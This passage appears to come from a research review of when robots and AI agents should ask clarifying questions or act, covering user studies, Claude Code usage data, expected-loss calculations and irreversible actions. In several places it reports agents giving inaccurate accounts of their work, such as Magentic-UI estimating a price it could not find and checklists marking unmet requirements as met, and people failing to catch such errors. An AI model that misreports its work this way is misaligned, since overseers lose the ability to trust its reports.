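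When a robot asks questions only if invited, people forget to invite them. Some participants said the session then felt like teaching the silent robot. This may help explain why, in this mode, four people failed to teach the exact concept, although the difference from the other modes was not significant. Cakmak and colleagues suggest letting experts invite questions, because they know when they need help. For novices, who are more likely to give examples that teach the robot nothing, they suggest having the robot ask under set conditions.

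Waiting to be invited to ask questions is even riskier for a robot that is unsure about an instruction. An owner who says "get rid of the old papers" probably doesn't realise that the instruction has two meanings, and so has no reason to invite a question.

### Why constant questions got more answers

Cakmak and colleagues found that people answered a smaller share of the robot's questions when it asked fewer of them, although the team had expected a larger share. They counted a question as answered if the teacher labelled the requested pair on the next turn.

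| When the robot asked | Questions per session | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 6.46 | 78.8% |
| Under set conditions | 3.04 | 68.6% |
| When invited | 3.29 | 65.6% |

The main reason seems to be that some questions were useless. The robot could ask for only one piece to change at a time. If the pair it needed differed in both pieces, it first had to ask about a pair in between, whose label it could already predict. The robot that asked under set conditions often waited until few useful pairs were left, so it needed this extra step more often. The next table divides the questions in two of the modes by whether the answer would have taught the robot anything.

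| Share of all questions | Asked every turn | Asked under set conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, answered | 78.2% | 64.1% |
| Useful, not answered | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Useless, answered | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Useless, not answered | 6.4% | 21.9% |

These figures imply that people answered about 84 percent of the useful questions when the robot asked every turn and 87 percent when it asked under set conditions. For useless questions, the rates were about 9 and 17 percent. People were therefore slightly more likely to answer either kind of question from the robot that asked less often. They answered a smaller share of its questions overall because 26 percent of them were useless, compared with 7 percent for the robot that asked every turn. If only 7 percent of its questions had been useless, people would have answered about 82 percent of its questions overall.

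This comparison calls for some caution because the whole experiment produced only about 155 questions in the first of these modes and 73 in the second. Some people also responded to a useless question by setting up the requested pair and testing the robot on it, which the researchers counted as no answer. But the pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that needless questions are what make a conversation tiring. It also suggests that people can often tell when a robot already has the answer.

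Cakmak and colleagues' second explanation is that a teacher who has been in charge from the start may be following a plan, so a late question can seem out of place even if it is useful. This may apply to the third mode, in which teachers left unanswered about a third of the questions they had just invited. The researchers did not separate the useful questions from the useless ones, so their figures can't show whether it does.

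People may also fail to answer because they haven't understood that the robot is asking. In an earlier, smaller experiment that Cakmak describes, Simon asked only with gestures, and most participants misread them. One was sorry to learn afterwards that she had answered none of the robot's questions. Another understood the gestures but found the questions inefficient, and said he sometimes gave in out of "pity".

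The content of a question also matters. Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish three types of question in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*. A robot learning to pour cereal could make an attempt and ask whether it was right, ask the person to demonstrate the movement from a new starting position, or ask whether a particular feature matters, such as the angle of its hand. Georgia Tech reported that 72 percent of participants called the questions about features the smartest. A robot told to fetch "the cup" could likewise ask a clarifying question about a feature, such as "Does the colour matter?" In a kitchen with a red and a blue cup in each of two places, the answer "no" would reduce the possibilities from four to two.

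### Requests to people with work of their own

Unlike Simon's teachers, the people CoBot asks for physical help are busy with their own work. CoBot is an office robot that needs someone to press the lift button. To find out when busy people would help, Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people online. Participants looked at maps of an office building and predicted whether they would help the robot in various situations.

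Being in a meeting, the number of requests in the past week and the time since the last request all had statistically significant effects on people's predicted willingness to help. Most participants would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4 percent would help from anywhere in the building. People were less willing to help again soon if their help had been unnecessary. When they reached the lift and found nobody else there, 69 percent were willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 47 percent when someone at the lift could have pressed the button. In the latter case, 83 percent said they would help again at some point.

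These predictions are about an imagined robot, and people may respond differently to a real one. When CoBot began travelling between floors, it completed 66 trips with help from people at the lift and waited a minute on average for help. The researchers had previously found that someone used the lift every five to ten minutes, depending on the floor. The robot got help sooner because people were curious and often followed it around.

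The novelty had worn off by the time of a second, preliminary trial. CoBot waited at the lift for an average of 190 seconds before leaving to look for someone in an office. That figure is not directly comparable with the first, because it measures how long the robot waited when no one helped. The researchers had set the waiting limit with a rule from a classic problem about whether to rent or buy skis. The robot waits about as long as it would need to fetch someone from an office, so the total time should never be more than about twice the time needed to fetch someone immediately. In simulations, waiting at the lift first halved the number of office visits on the busier floor and cut them by a fifth on the quieter one.

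*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment on how people behave when a robot asks repeatedly. In a computer game, 140 online participants each played an IT administrator who moved around an office and maintained its computers. A mail robot sometimes asked the participant to lead it to a room. Each participant was sometimes free, sometimes moderately busy and sometimes very busy, with a time limit after which they lost points. The robot asked in 20 to 100 percent of its encounters with a participant, depending on the participant's group.

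Over 1,260 requests, participants led the robot to the right room 29.3 percent of the time. They clicked "Can't Help" 21.3 percent of the time and ignored the robot 45.3 percent of the time. The rest were mistakes or abandoned attempts. The researchers summarised the results in this formula:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h + c₁ + c₂b + c₃bρ)))

Here h is how helpful a particular person tends to be, b is how busy they are and ρ is how often the robot has recently asked them. The values of c₁, c₂ and c₃ come from the experiment. Because ρ appears only in a product with b, frequent asking makes no difference to someone with free time, but it reduces the chance of help more as people get busier. The researchers found this pattern by adding factors one at a time and keeping those that significantly improved the predictions.

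The effect of frequent requests may depend on how busy people are, which would reconcile the other findings. Rosenthal and Veloso's participants, who were imagining a working day, expected frequent requests to make them less willing to help. Simon's teachers, who could give the robot their full attention, answered more than three-quarters of a constant stream of questions. The type of request may also matter, since people may object more to walking down a corridor than to swapping a piece of paper. No experiment varied both the type of request and the person's workload, so these explanations can't yet be separated.

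In the game, some people helped the robot only when they were free, while others helped even at the risk of being late. One person thought the robot should have been smart enough to know the layout of the building. Nanavati and colleagues built a robot that learned how helpful each person was and took their workload into account. Compared with robots that ignored one of these factors, it asked less often, received more help on average and scored about 1.5 times as high.

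The overall rate of 29.3 percent is only slightly above the 22 percent that the desk-papers robot needs. If the same share of owners answered, asking would have an expected loss of about 4.2, compared with 4.5 for archiving the papers immediately. But owners have a reason to answer questions about their own papers, whereas the participants gained nothing by helping the mail robot. They earned 5 dollars for a 35-minute study and lost points when they were late, which probably encouraged them to concentrate on their assigned work. They also wouldn't have to deal with the same robot the next day, so the experiment can't show whether people become less willing to help over months.

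The closest figure for clarification at work is the 46 percent that Kuo and colleagues found among programmers. This is well above 22 percent, but it comes from only 15 people.

### Whether asking affects trust

A robot that asks for help reveals something it can't do, and designers may worry that this makes people trust it less. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, tested the effect of what a robot says when it needs physical help. In 90-second videos, a robot led a visitor through a university building and needed the visitor to press the lift buttons. The 364 participants each watched one of four versions, in which the robot mentioned its limitations, its intentions, both or neither.

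In one version, the robot asked the visitor to press the button and added that it couldn't quite reach. In another, it said that pressing the button would call the lift. Participants then rated how much they liked and trusted the robot, how ambiguous its requests were, and whether they would use it.

| Rating | Limitations mentioned | Limitations not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 3.77 | 3.24 |
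| Ambiguity of requests (1 to 7) | 1.87 | 3.52 |
| Willingness to use the robot (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 4.26 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Mentioning limitations had no significant effect on trust in the robot's competence or honesty. Mentioning intentions made people like the robot slightly more but had no effect on their trust in it or willingness to use it. Mentioning intentions alone made the requests seem more ambiguous, perhaps because a stated destination doesn't explain why the robot needs help.

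The title is somewhat misleading, because nobody in the experiment helped a robot. The measure of willingness to use the robot also included items such as whether it seemed fun. The statements about limitations were friendlier, too. In one, the robot told the visitor it was good that they were there to press the button. People may have responded to the warmth as much as to the admission, and a statistical analysis found that liking explained much of the effect on willingness. The safest conclusion is that a short explanation makes a request clearer and doesn't noticeably reduce trust. For the desk papers, the robot could say, "I can't tell whether you want these destroyed or stored."

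Nothing went wrong in these videos. To test whether asking protects trust, researchers would have to compare a robot that asks with one that guesses and is sometimes wrong, let people correct the mistakes, and measure both trust and total time. The experiments described here cover only parts of this. Whitney and colleagues compared speed and accuracy, and Cameron and colleagues measured trust after a request that the visitor in the video simply carried out. Nanavati and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to help a robot they had seen fail, and other research in which people found robots that asked for help more usable. Both results favour asking, but they come from separate experiments on physical help.

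Questions can also make a robot seem worse. Simon's questions raised its ratings for intelligence, but the students in the experiment by Mannem and colleagues rated their robot less helpful when it asked. This may be because the students saw no benefit from answering, whereas Simon's teachers could test the robot and see it improve. If so, people should think better of an agent's questions when it shows them how it used their answers.

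### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Experiments with robots usually last less than an hour, while records from everyday software cover far more questions over a much longer time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had the Claude model classify the sessions rather than reading them themselves.

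Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and both happened more often as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than the interruptions did. This fits the value of information if complex tasks leave more unspecified and wrong guesses on them take longer to repair. But Anthropic can't say whether the agent stopped at the right moments or asked unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before it starts, may also affect how often it asks.

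The next table gives the five most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13 percent of the stops were plainly about what the user meant by a vague request. The largest group, in which the agent offered a choice between approaches, is borderline. If a programmer asks for faster page loading, for example, the agent might offer to compress the images or to store copies of them. The programmer may have had one of these in mind, or may never have thought about it. Even if all such choices count as clarification, they and the vague requests make up just under half of the stops.

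In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. A well-chosen question might have made some of these interruptions unnecessary. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5 percent because users had changed their requirements.

Habits also differed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

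Other explanations are possible. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more comfortable with automation from the start, and people who disliked the agent had probably left before reaching 750 sessions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

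Supervision did not increase on every measure in the same study. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models, people seemed to be involved in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Claude Code, however, asked more often on complex tasks, so how often an agent asks can't be used to measure total human oversight. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

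### Why use does not measure tolerance

The Claude Code figures measure what the agent and its users did, not how many questions people would tolerate. The model decides when to ask, so a higher rate of questions on complex tasks is better evidence of the model's behavior than of users' patience. Simon's teachers could ignore a question and carry on with the lesson, but a programmer whose agent has stopped may answer only to get it moving again. The data would not distinguish that programmer from one who was glad to be asked.

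The figures may also overstate people's tolerance for questions, because annoyed users can drop out of the data by writing longer instructions, telling the agent to stop asking or switching to another product. To measure tolerance, a company would have to randomly vary how readily the agent asks, then compare how often people answer, change their settings or give up.

Approvals are an even poorer guide to how people feel about clarifying questions. A user who allows every action in advance may still want the agent to ask which of two files they meant. At the time of the study, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so part of the rise from 20 to 40 percent may just reflect people discovering that they could change this setting.

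By August 2026, Anthropic had switched the default on several plans to auto mode, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. A new user on one of these plans can therefore work without routine approvals from the first session, before having any experience of the agent or deciding to trust it.

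## Acting first and letting the user correct the mistake

An agent that works without routine approvals relies on the user to step in when something goes wrong. It can handle an unclear instruction the same way, by acting on its best guess and letting the user correct any mistake. The user then has to respond only when the guess is wrong, instead of answering a question every time. Guessing can therefore be better even when a correction takes several times as much effort as an answer, provided the user notices the mistake in time.

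### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Suppose the household robot puts the old papers in a recycling bin instead of the shredder. An owner who wanted them gone is satisfied, and an owner who wanted them kept can take them out again until the bin lorry comes. The expected loss from guessing is:

Expected loss = (1 − p) × [d × k + (1 − d) × L]

Here p is the chance that the guess is right, d is the chance that the user notices a wrong guess in time, k is the loss from correcting it, and L is the full loss if the user doesn't notice.

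Suppose p is 0.9, k is 3, L is 100 and the penalty for asking a question is 1. The owner might notice 95 percent of mistakes if the bin is next to the desk, but only 80 percent if it is in the garage.

| Place of the bin | d | Expected loss from guessing | Loss from asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the desk | 0.95 | 0.1 × (2.85 + 5) = 0.785 | 1 | Act |
| In the garage | 0.8 | 0.1 × (2.4 + 20) = 2.24 | 1 | Ask |

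The better choice changes when d is about 0.93. Even with the bin next to the desk, the one mistake in twenty that the owner misses adds more to the expected loss (0.5) than the nineteen the owner catches combined (0.285). Making mistakes easier to notice therefore helps more than making them easier to correct. With the bin in the garage, halving k lowers the expected loss only from 2.24 to 2.12, while moving the bin next to the desk lowers it to 0.785.

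If the owner noticed every mistake, guessing would be better than asking whenever the guess had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. With the shredder, the owner notices the mistake too late, and the same guess has an expected loss of 10.

### What an agent learns by acting

A correction also tells the agent what the user meant. REVOIR, the method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, accounts for this. It takes the expected score of the answer the agent would give now and adds the chance of a correction multiplied by the expected score of the corrected answer.

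In the earlier Santa example, answering immediately had an expected score of 0.6. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at one minus the probability of the most likely interpretation, so here it is 0.4. If the corrected answer would score 1, acting first has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as asking first. Any penalty for asking then makes acting the better choice.

The researchers ran each method twice on the same ambiguous questions. In one run the first answer was final, and in the other a simulated user could correct it. The table shows the average number of messages with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The larger word budget allows 300 words to read and 150 to write per message, and the smallest allows 100 to read and 50 to write.

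| Method | Questions, answer final | Questions, answer correctable | Corrections | Total with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, larger budget | 5.18 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 3.63 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| Information gain, larger budget | 8.18 | 7.77 | 1.48 | 9.25 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |
| Ask until the belief is concentrated enough | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |

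Letting the user correct mistakes reduced the total number of clarifications only for REVOIR, and even REVOIR's total rose at the smallest budget. REVOIR's main benefit was less effort for the user, since its answers scored about the same as those from ordinary prompting (0.569 and 0.568, with corrections at the larger budget).

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction from its own uncertainty and does not account for whether the user will notice the error. It also applies no penalty for a correction unless the correction is long. In the formula, this amounts to treating d as nearly 1 and k as nearly 0, which suits a factual answer that the user is waiting to read. Even so, the simulated user had accepted 7 of the 15 final answers that human reviewers rejected in a sample of the conversations.

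Actions can be informative even when nobody corrects them. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game Battleship for two partners. The captain tries to sink ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares, and the partner can see the whole board. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square, which reveals whether a ship is there, or asks the partner a yes-or-no question. The captain can fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 questions per game.

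The researchers gave language models a rule for choosing between asking and firing. The captain should ask if the best shot's expected chance of a hit after an answer, multiplied by 0.95 to favour acting sooner, is higher than its chance now. If the best shot has a 0.50 chance now and an answer is expected to raise it to 0.60, the discounted value is 0.57 and the captain should ask. If the answer is expected to raise it only to 0.52, the discounted value is 0.494 and the captain should fire. The rule undervalues firing because it leaves out what a miss would reveal about the remaining squares.

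The 42 human players and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, several early and some later. Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model, tended to use up all 15 of its questions near the start. The rule spread Llama-4-Scout's questions out. Combined with calculated choices of questions and shots, the rule raised the model's targeting score from 0.367 to 0.764, above GPT-5's 0.716. That gain comes from all three changes, so it doesn't show how much the change in timing contributed.

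Battleship is close to ideal for learning by acting. A miss uses up only one shot, and the captain sees it immediately. The result of a shot is also more reliable than a partner's answer, since human partners answered only 92.5 percent of questions correctly. A robot that puts papers in a bin, by contrast, can't tell whether it made a mistake unless the owner looks.

### Doing part of the task

An agent can reduce the risk of a guess by starting with the steps that every interpretation requires, such as picking the papers up from the desk. The owner may then see what is happening and say what they want before the robot has to choose. To find these steps, the agent can work out its best plan for each interpretation and look for the steps that all the plans share, since taking any other step would mean guessing.

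When the remaining steps differ, the agent may still be able to do a less precise version of the task, as LookOut did when it opened the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing a time. Reducing precision in this way is the eighth of the twelve principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper.

Suppose that filling in the right appointment saves the user 10 seconds, filling in the wrong one wastes 8, and opening the calendar to the right week saves 6. Filling in the appointment then saves more time on average only if the program has more than about a 78 percent chance of getting it right. Below that, opening the right week is better, even though the user still has to enter the appointment.

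Horvitz's neighbouring principles call for quick ways to stop or reject a service and easy ways to refine its results. When LookOut filled in an appointment, it left the form open for the user to edit and save. The user had to look at the guess before it took effect, which raises d, and could change the time without starting again, which lowers k.

### Acting and stating the assumption

A robot can also raise d by telling the owner what it assumed: "I put the papers in the recycling bin. Tell me if you wanted to keep them." The owner doesn't have to reply if the guess was right, so the message should be less trouble than a question.

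Suppose the message raises d from 0.8 to 0.95 for the bin in the garage. The expected loss falls from 2.24 to 0.785 plus the effort of reading the message. Sending the message is better than acting silently if that effort is below 1.455, but it is better than asking only if the effort is below 0.215. The robot might as well ask if the owner has to stop work to read the message.

The message also has to make people notice mistakes, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Half the answers were wrong. For some tasks, participants saw the agent's steps and screenshots. For others, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links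 to the evidence.

When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the lists and 271 without them. But the lists didn't help them find more errors, since the paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The lists also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without them. The ticks on the checklist may have contributed, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

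This is a weak test of announcing a single assumption, since participants had a lot to read in about five minutes. They were also checking answers to other people's questions, so they had no intent of their own to compare with the assumptions. Several said the list would be more useful in everyday work.

Such a list can reveal choices that have little to do with the user. When Magentic-UI looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which shows them all on one page, it assumed the user lived in Washington state. For the Seattle Aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it assumed the user lived elsewhere. The agent seems to have followed the easiest path through each website. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every such choice would overburden users, and they do not specify which ones justify an interruption.

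### Planning for several formulas at once

If each interpretation is a candidate specification written as a formula, a planner can look for a plan that satisfies more than one. Shah and colleagues call this planning with uncertain specifications. After each step, their planner rewrites every formula to show what remains to be done. "Eventually the plate is on the table" requires nothing more once the plate is there, and "never place the fork" becomes false as soon as the robot places the fork. The planner can therefore work out in advance which interpretations a step would rule out.

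In the earlier table-setting example from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, both formulas require the bowl and forbid the fork. The less likely formula, with probability 0.3, also requires the robot to place the plate before the bowl. The robot's plan depends on which of Shah and colleagues' four criteria the designer chooses.

| Criterion | What the robot tries to satisfy | Result at the table |
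|---|---|---|
| Most likely | The formula with the highest probability | Bowl; the plate is optional |
| Maximum coverage | As many formulas as possible | Plate, then bowl |
| Minimum regret | The formulas with the most probability in total | Plate, then bowl |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | The likeliest formulas that add up to at least 70% | Bowl; the plate is optional |

The minimum regret criterion adds the probability of each satisfied formula to the score and subtracts the probability of each broken one. Placing the plate and then the bowl scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, and placing only the bowl scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

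Maximum coverage and minimum regret can lead to opposite choices when formulas conflict. Suppose three formulas have probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and the robot can satisfy either the first two or the third. A robot using maximum coverage would satisfy the first two, even though there is only a 20 percent chance that the user meant either of them, while one using minimum regret would satisfy the third. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, all of whom the robot should satisfy if it can. Minimum regret is more suitable when the probabilities express doubt about what one person wants. The other two criteria require less computation.

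The researchers tested three of the criteria on a robot arm that laid eight pieces of tableware. Three of the pieces were stacked, so the arm had to place them in a fixed order. A program had derived 25 candidate formulas from 30 human demonstrations, and the correct formula was only the fourth most likely.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Successes by the robot | Failures in 20,000 simulations | Different orders in simulation |
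|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 12 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | 3 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | 4 | 20 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the rules about order, so a robot that relied on it failed about half the time in simulation. Adding two more formulas almost eliminated the failures, without the robot asking anyone a question. The more cautious robots used fewer of the 6,720 valid orders, but that should not matter to a diner. Caution has greater drawbacks when satisfying every formula means extra work or a worse result, and satisfying them all is impossible when they conflict, as they do for the papers.

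### Mistakes that users miss

When an agent relies on corrections, the user has to check its work, and catching the few wrong results means looking at many right ones. The amount of checking can vary even between similarly accurate systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent.

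People who do check often miss the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 these faults. For 34 of the 43 faults they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

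In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but they often tested the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but running the supplied example again might not. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, so a high d can take a lot of the user's time.

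If the owner of the papers noticed and corrected only 39 percent of mistakes, as these programmers did, guessing would have an expected loss of about 6.2. Even at 75 percent, the rate participants achieved on the easiest task, the loss would be 2.7, so the robot should ask. But the comparison may be too pessimistic, because an owner who wanted the papers kept can recognise the mistake by looking in the bin. Participants also readily spotted the coding agent's faults when a failed check pointed them out.

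Users who notice a mistake can't always get it fixed. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked Magentic-UI how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the formula, d should therefore be the chance that the user notices the mistake and gets it fixed, and k should include any failed attempts to fix it.

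The same study also gives a reason to act early. Several participants changed what they wanted after seeing a partial or finished result, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. Asking at the start could not have revealed these preferences because the participants didn't have them yet.

Watching an agent can also narrow the user's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people and agents on interfaces with manipulative designs. Human supervision helped agents avoid more of the traps, but it was mentally demanding, and people focused on the path the agent had chosen. A user who does this may check that each step works without considering whether the agent is pursuing the right goal.

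Users may also check less when the agent is usually right. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the pattern holds, d can fall as p rises. Suppose the robot improves from 90 to 95 percent correct guesses, and the owner finds fewer mistakes and so looks in the bin less often, which lowers d from 0.95 to 0.8. The expected loss from guessing rises from 0.785 to 1.12, so the more accurate robot should ask.

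## Actions that cannot be undone

If a robot shreds the wrong papers, correcting it afterwards won't bring them back, so it has to prevent the mistake. It can ask first, look for more evidence, or take a step it can reverse.

### How the stakes move the threshold

Suppose the robot can only shred the papers or ask first, and the owner's answer is reliable. Let p be the chance that shredding is right, L the loss from shredding wrongly and c the question cost. Shredding immediately has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, which is less than c only when:

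p > 1 − c/L

The table shows this threshold for a question cost of 1.

| Loss from a wrong action (L) | Confidence needed to act | Added expected loss if confidence is one point too high | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 299 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 100 | About 30,000 |

The last two columns concern calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and how often it is right. Being one percentage point too confident hardly matters when a mistake loses 5. But when a mistake loses 10,000, an agent that reports 0.9999 confidence and is right only 99 percent of the time acts at an expected loss of 100, when asking would lose only 1.

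Calibration at this level is also hard to check. The last column gives the number of times in a row an agent must be right before a tester can be 95 percent sure that its error rate is below the limit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a benchmark of 2,000 ambiguous questions. Even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 0.15 percent. That would justify acting without asking when a mistake loses up to about 670, but not 10,000.

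Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models are far from this standard, though neither tested confidence near 0.9999. In tests by Dong and colleagues, one agent was 90 percent confident in a wrong diagnosis. In tests by You and colleagues, a model's confidence on each question was hardly more useful than its average accuracy.

A designer can allow for overconfidence by capping the agent's confidence at the highest level that tests support. If that level is 0.99, the agent should ask whenever a wrong action would be more than 100 times as bad as asking, even if its own confidence estimate is higher.

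One answer may not be enough when the stakes are very high. Suppose the papers are worth 10,000, there is a 0.9 chance that the owner wants them shredded, and the owner gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. After one question, the robot has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 from shredding papers that the owner wanted to keep. If it responds to "shred" by asking "This will destroy them for good. Are you sure?", that loss falls to 0.1, while the extra question adds an expected cost of about 0.9. This assumes that the owner's two mistakes are independent, so the second question gives no protection if the owner says yes to both without listening.

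### The value of keeping a choice open

Sometimes the owner can't answer now, but the robot will know more later. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed such decisions, including whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. They showed that a decision-maker who will learn more should place extra value on the reversible choice, because it leaves them free to use the new information. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value.

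Suppose the owner is on a flight, and there is a 0.97 chance that they meant "shred". As before, wrongly shredding the papers has a loss of 100, and leaving unwanted papers in the archive has a loss of 5. The robot can also archive the papers today and shred them tomorrow, which adds a loss of 1 for the delay and extra handling.

| Plan | The robot learns nothing by tomorrow | The owner says tomorrow what they meant |
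|---|---|---|
| Shred today | 0.03 × 100 = 3 | 3 |
| Archive today, decide tomorrow | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 |

If the robot will learn nothing by tomorrow, it should shred the papers today, because shredding would still be the better guess tomorrow and waiting would add a loss of 1. If the owner will say by then what they meant, the robot should archive the papers today and decide tomorrow whether to shred them. The information lowers the expected loss of that plan by 3.03, which is the quasi-option value. It doesn't lower the expected loss of shredding today, because the robot couldn't recover the papers.

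Archiving first is better as long as the chance that the owner will call is above about one third. But caution gets no credit if the robot will learn nothing that could change its decision.

Waiting can be irreversible too. An agent that delays buying a plane ticket may lose the last seat. When acting and waiting would each cause a permanent loss, the agent has to compare the two losses.

### A robot that weighed the danger of each command

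Most of the robots that fetch objects lose the same number of points for any wrong object. *Reducing Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sattar and Dudek, 2014) lets the loss depend on the task. Its robot, Aqua2, works underwater alongside a diver, who gives it commands by showing it printed markers. A misread command does little harm if it makes Aqua2 take an extra picture, but if it makes the robot swim too far, the diver may lose sight of it or have to stay underwater longer to recover it.

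Aqua2 decides whether to seek confirmation in four steps:

1. It estimates which sequence of commands the diver meant. For this it uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a hidden sequence from noisy observations.
2. It simulates the task and adds up the risks and running costs, based on factors such as the time taken and the distance from the diver.
3. It combines this total with its uncertainty about the commands in a single score. Higher costs and greater uncertainty both raise the score.
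4. It asks for confirmation if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise carries out the task.

The robot sets the threshold by averaging how dangerous each valid sequence the diver could have meant would be. If every possible meaning would send the robot dangerously far away, the average is also high, so the robot may go without asking. The threshold 1 − c/L avoids this problem because it compares the danger with the burden of a question.

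Sattar and Dudek tested the method with 10 people, who each entered three programs three times, for a total of 90 trials. To make errors likely, the researchers had them enter commands as mouse strokes in 18 directions, 20 degrees apart. Only one of the programs, a long trip away from the operator, was supposed to trigger a confirmation.

Confirmations made entering a program take about 50 percent longer. In one trial, a participant entered 27 seconds instead of 18 for two commands and told the robot to follow a target without first calibrating its tracker. The request for confirmation led them to notice and correct the mistakes.

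Sattar and Dudek conclude that confirmations lowered the overall cost of action, but the experiment measured only the time they added. No robot carried out the programs, so there were no failures to count. Participants also knew in advance whether to expect a confirmation, and they re-entered each program until the robot responded as expected. In later trials in a pool and a lake, the real robot asked before high-cost tasks and carried out low-cost ones without asking, but the researchers collected no quantitative data.

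A confirmation can still be worth 50 percent more time. If entering a program takes a minute, the confirmation adds 30 seconds. If losing the robot would mean eight hours of searching, the confirmation saves time on average when its chance of preventing the loss is above about one in a thousand.

### Why some agents must keep asking

Aqua2 can estimate danger in a simulator. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may not have one, and it can't safely learn by trying things out if one mistake could be irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how much help such an agent needs. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

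Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1. This is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs over all T rounds:

P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

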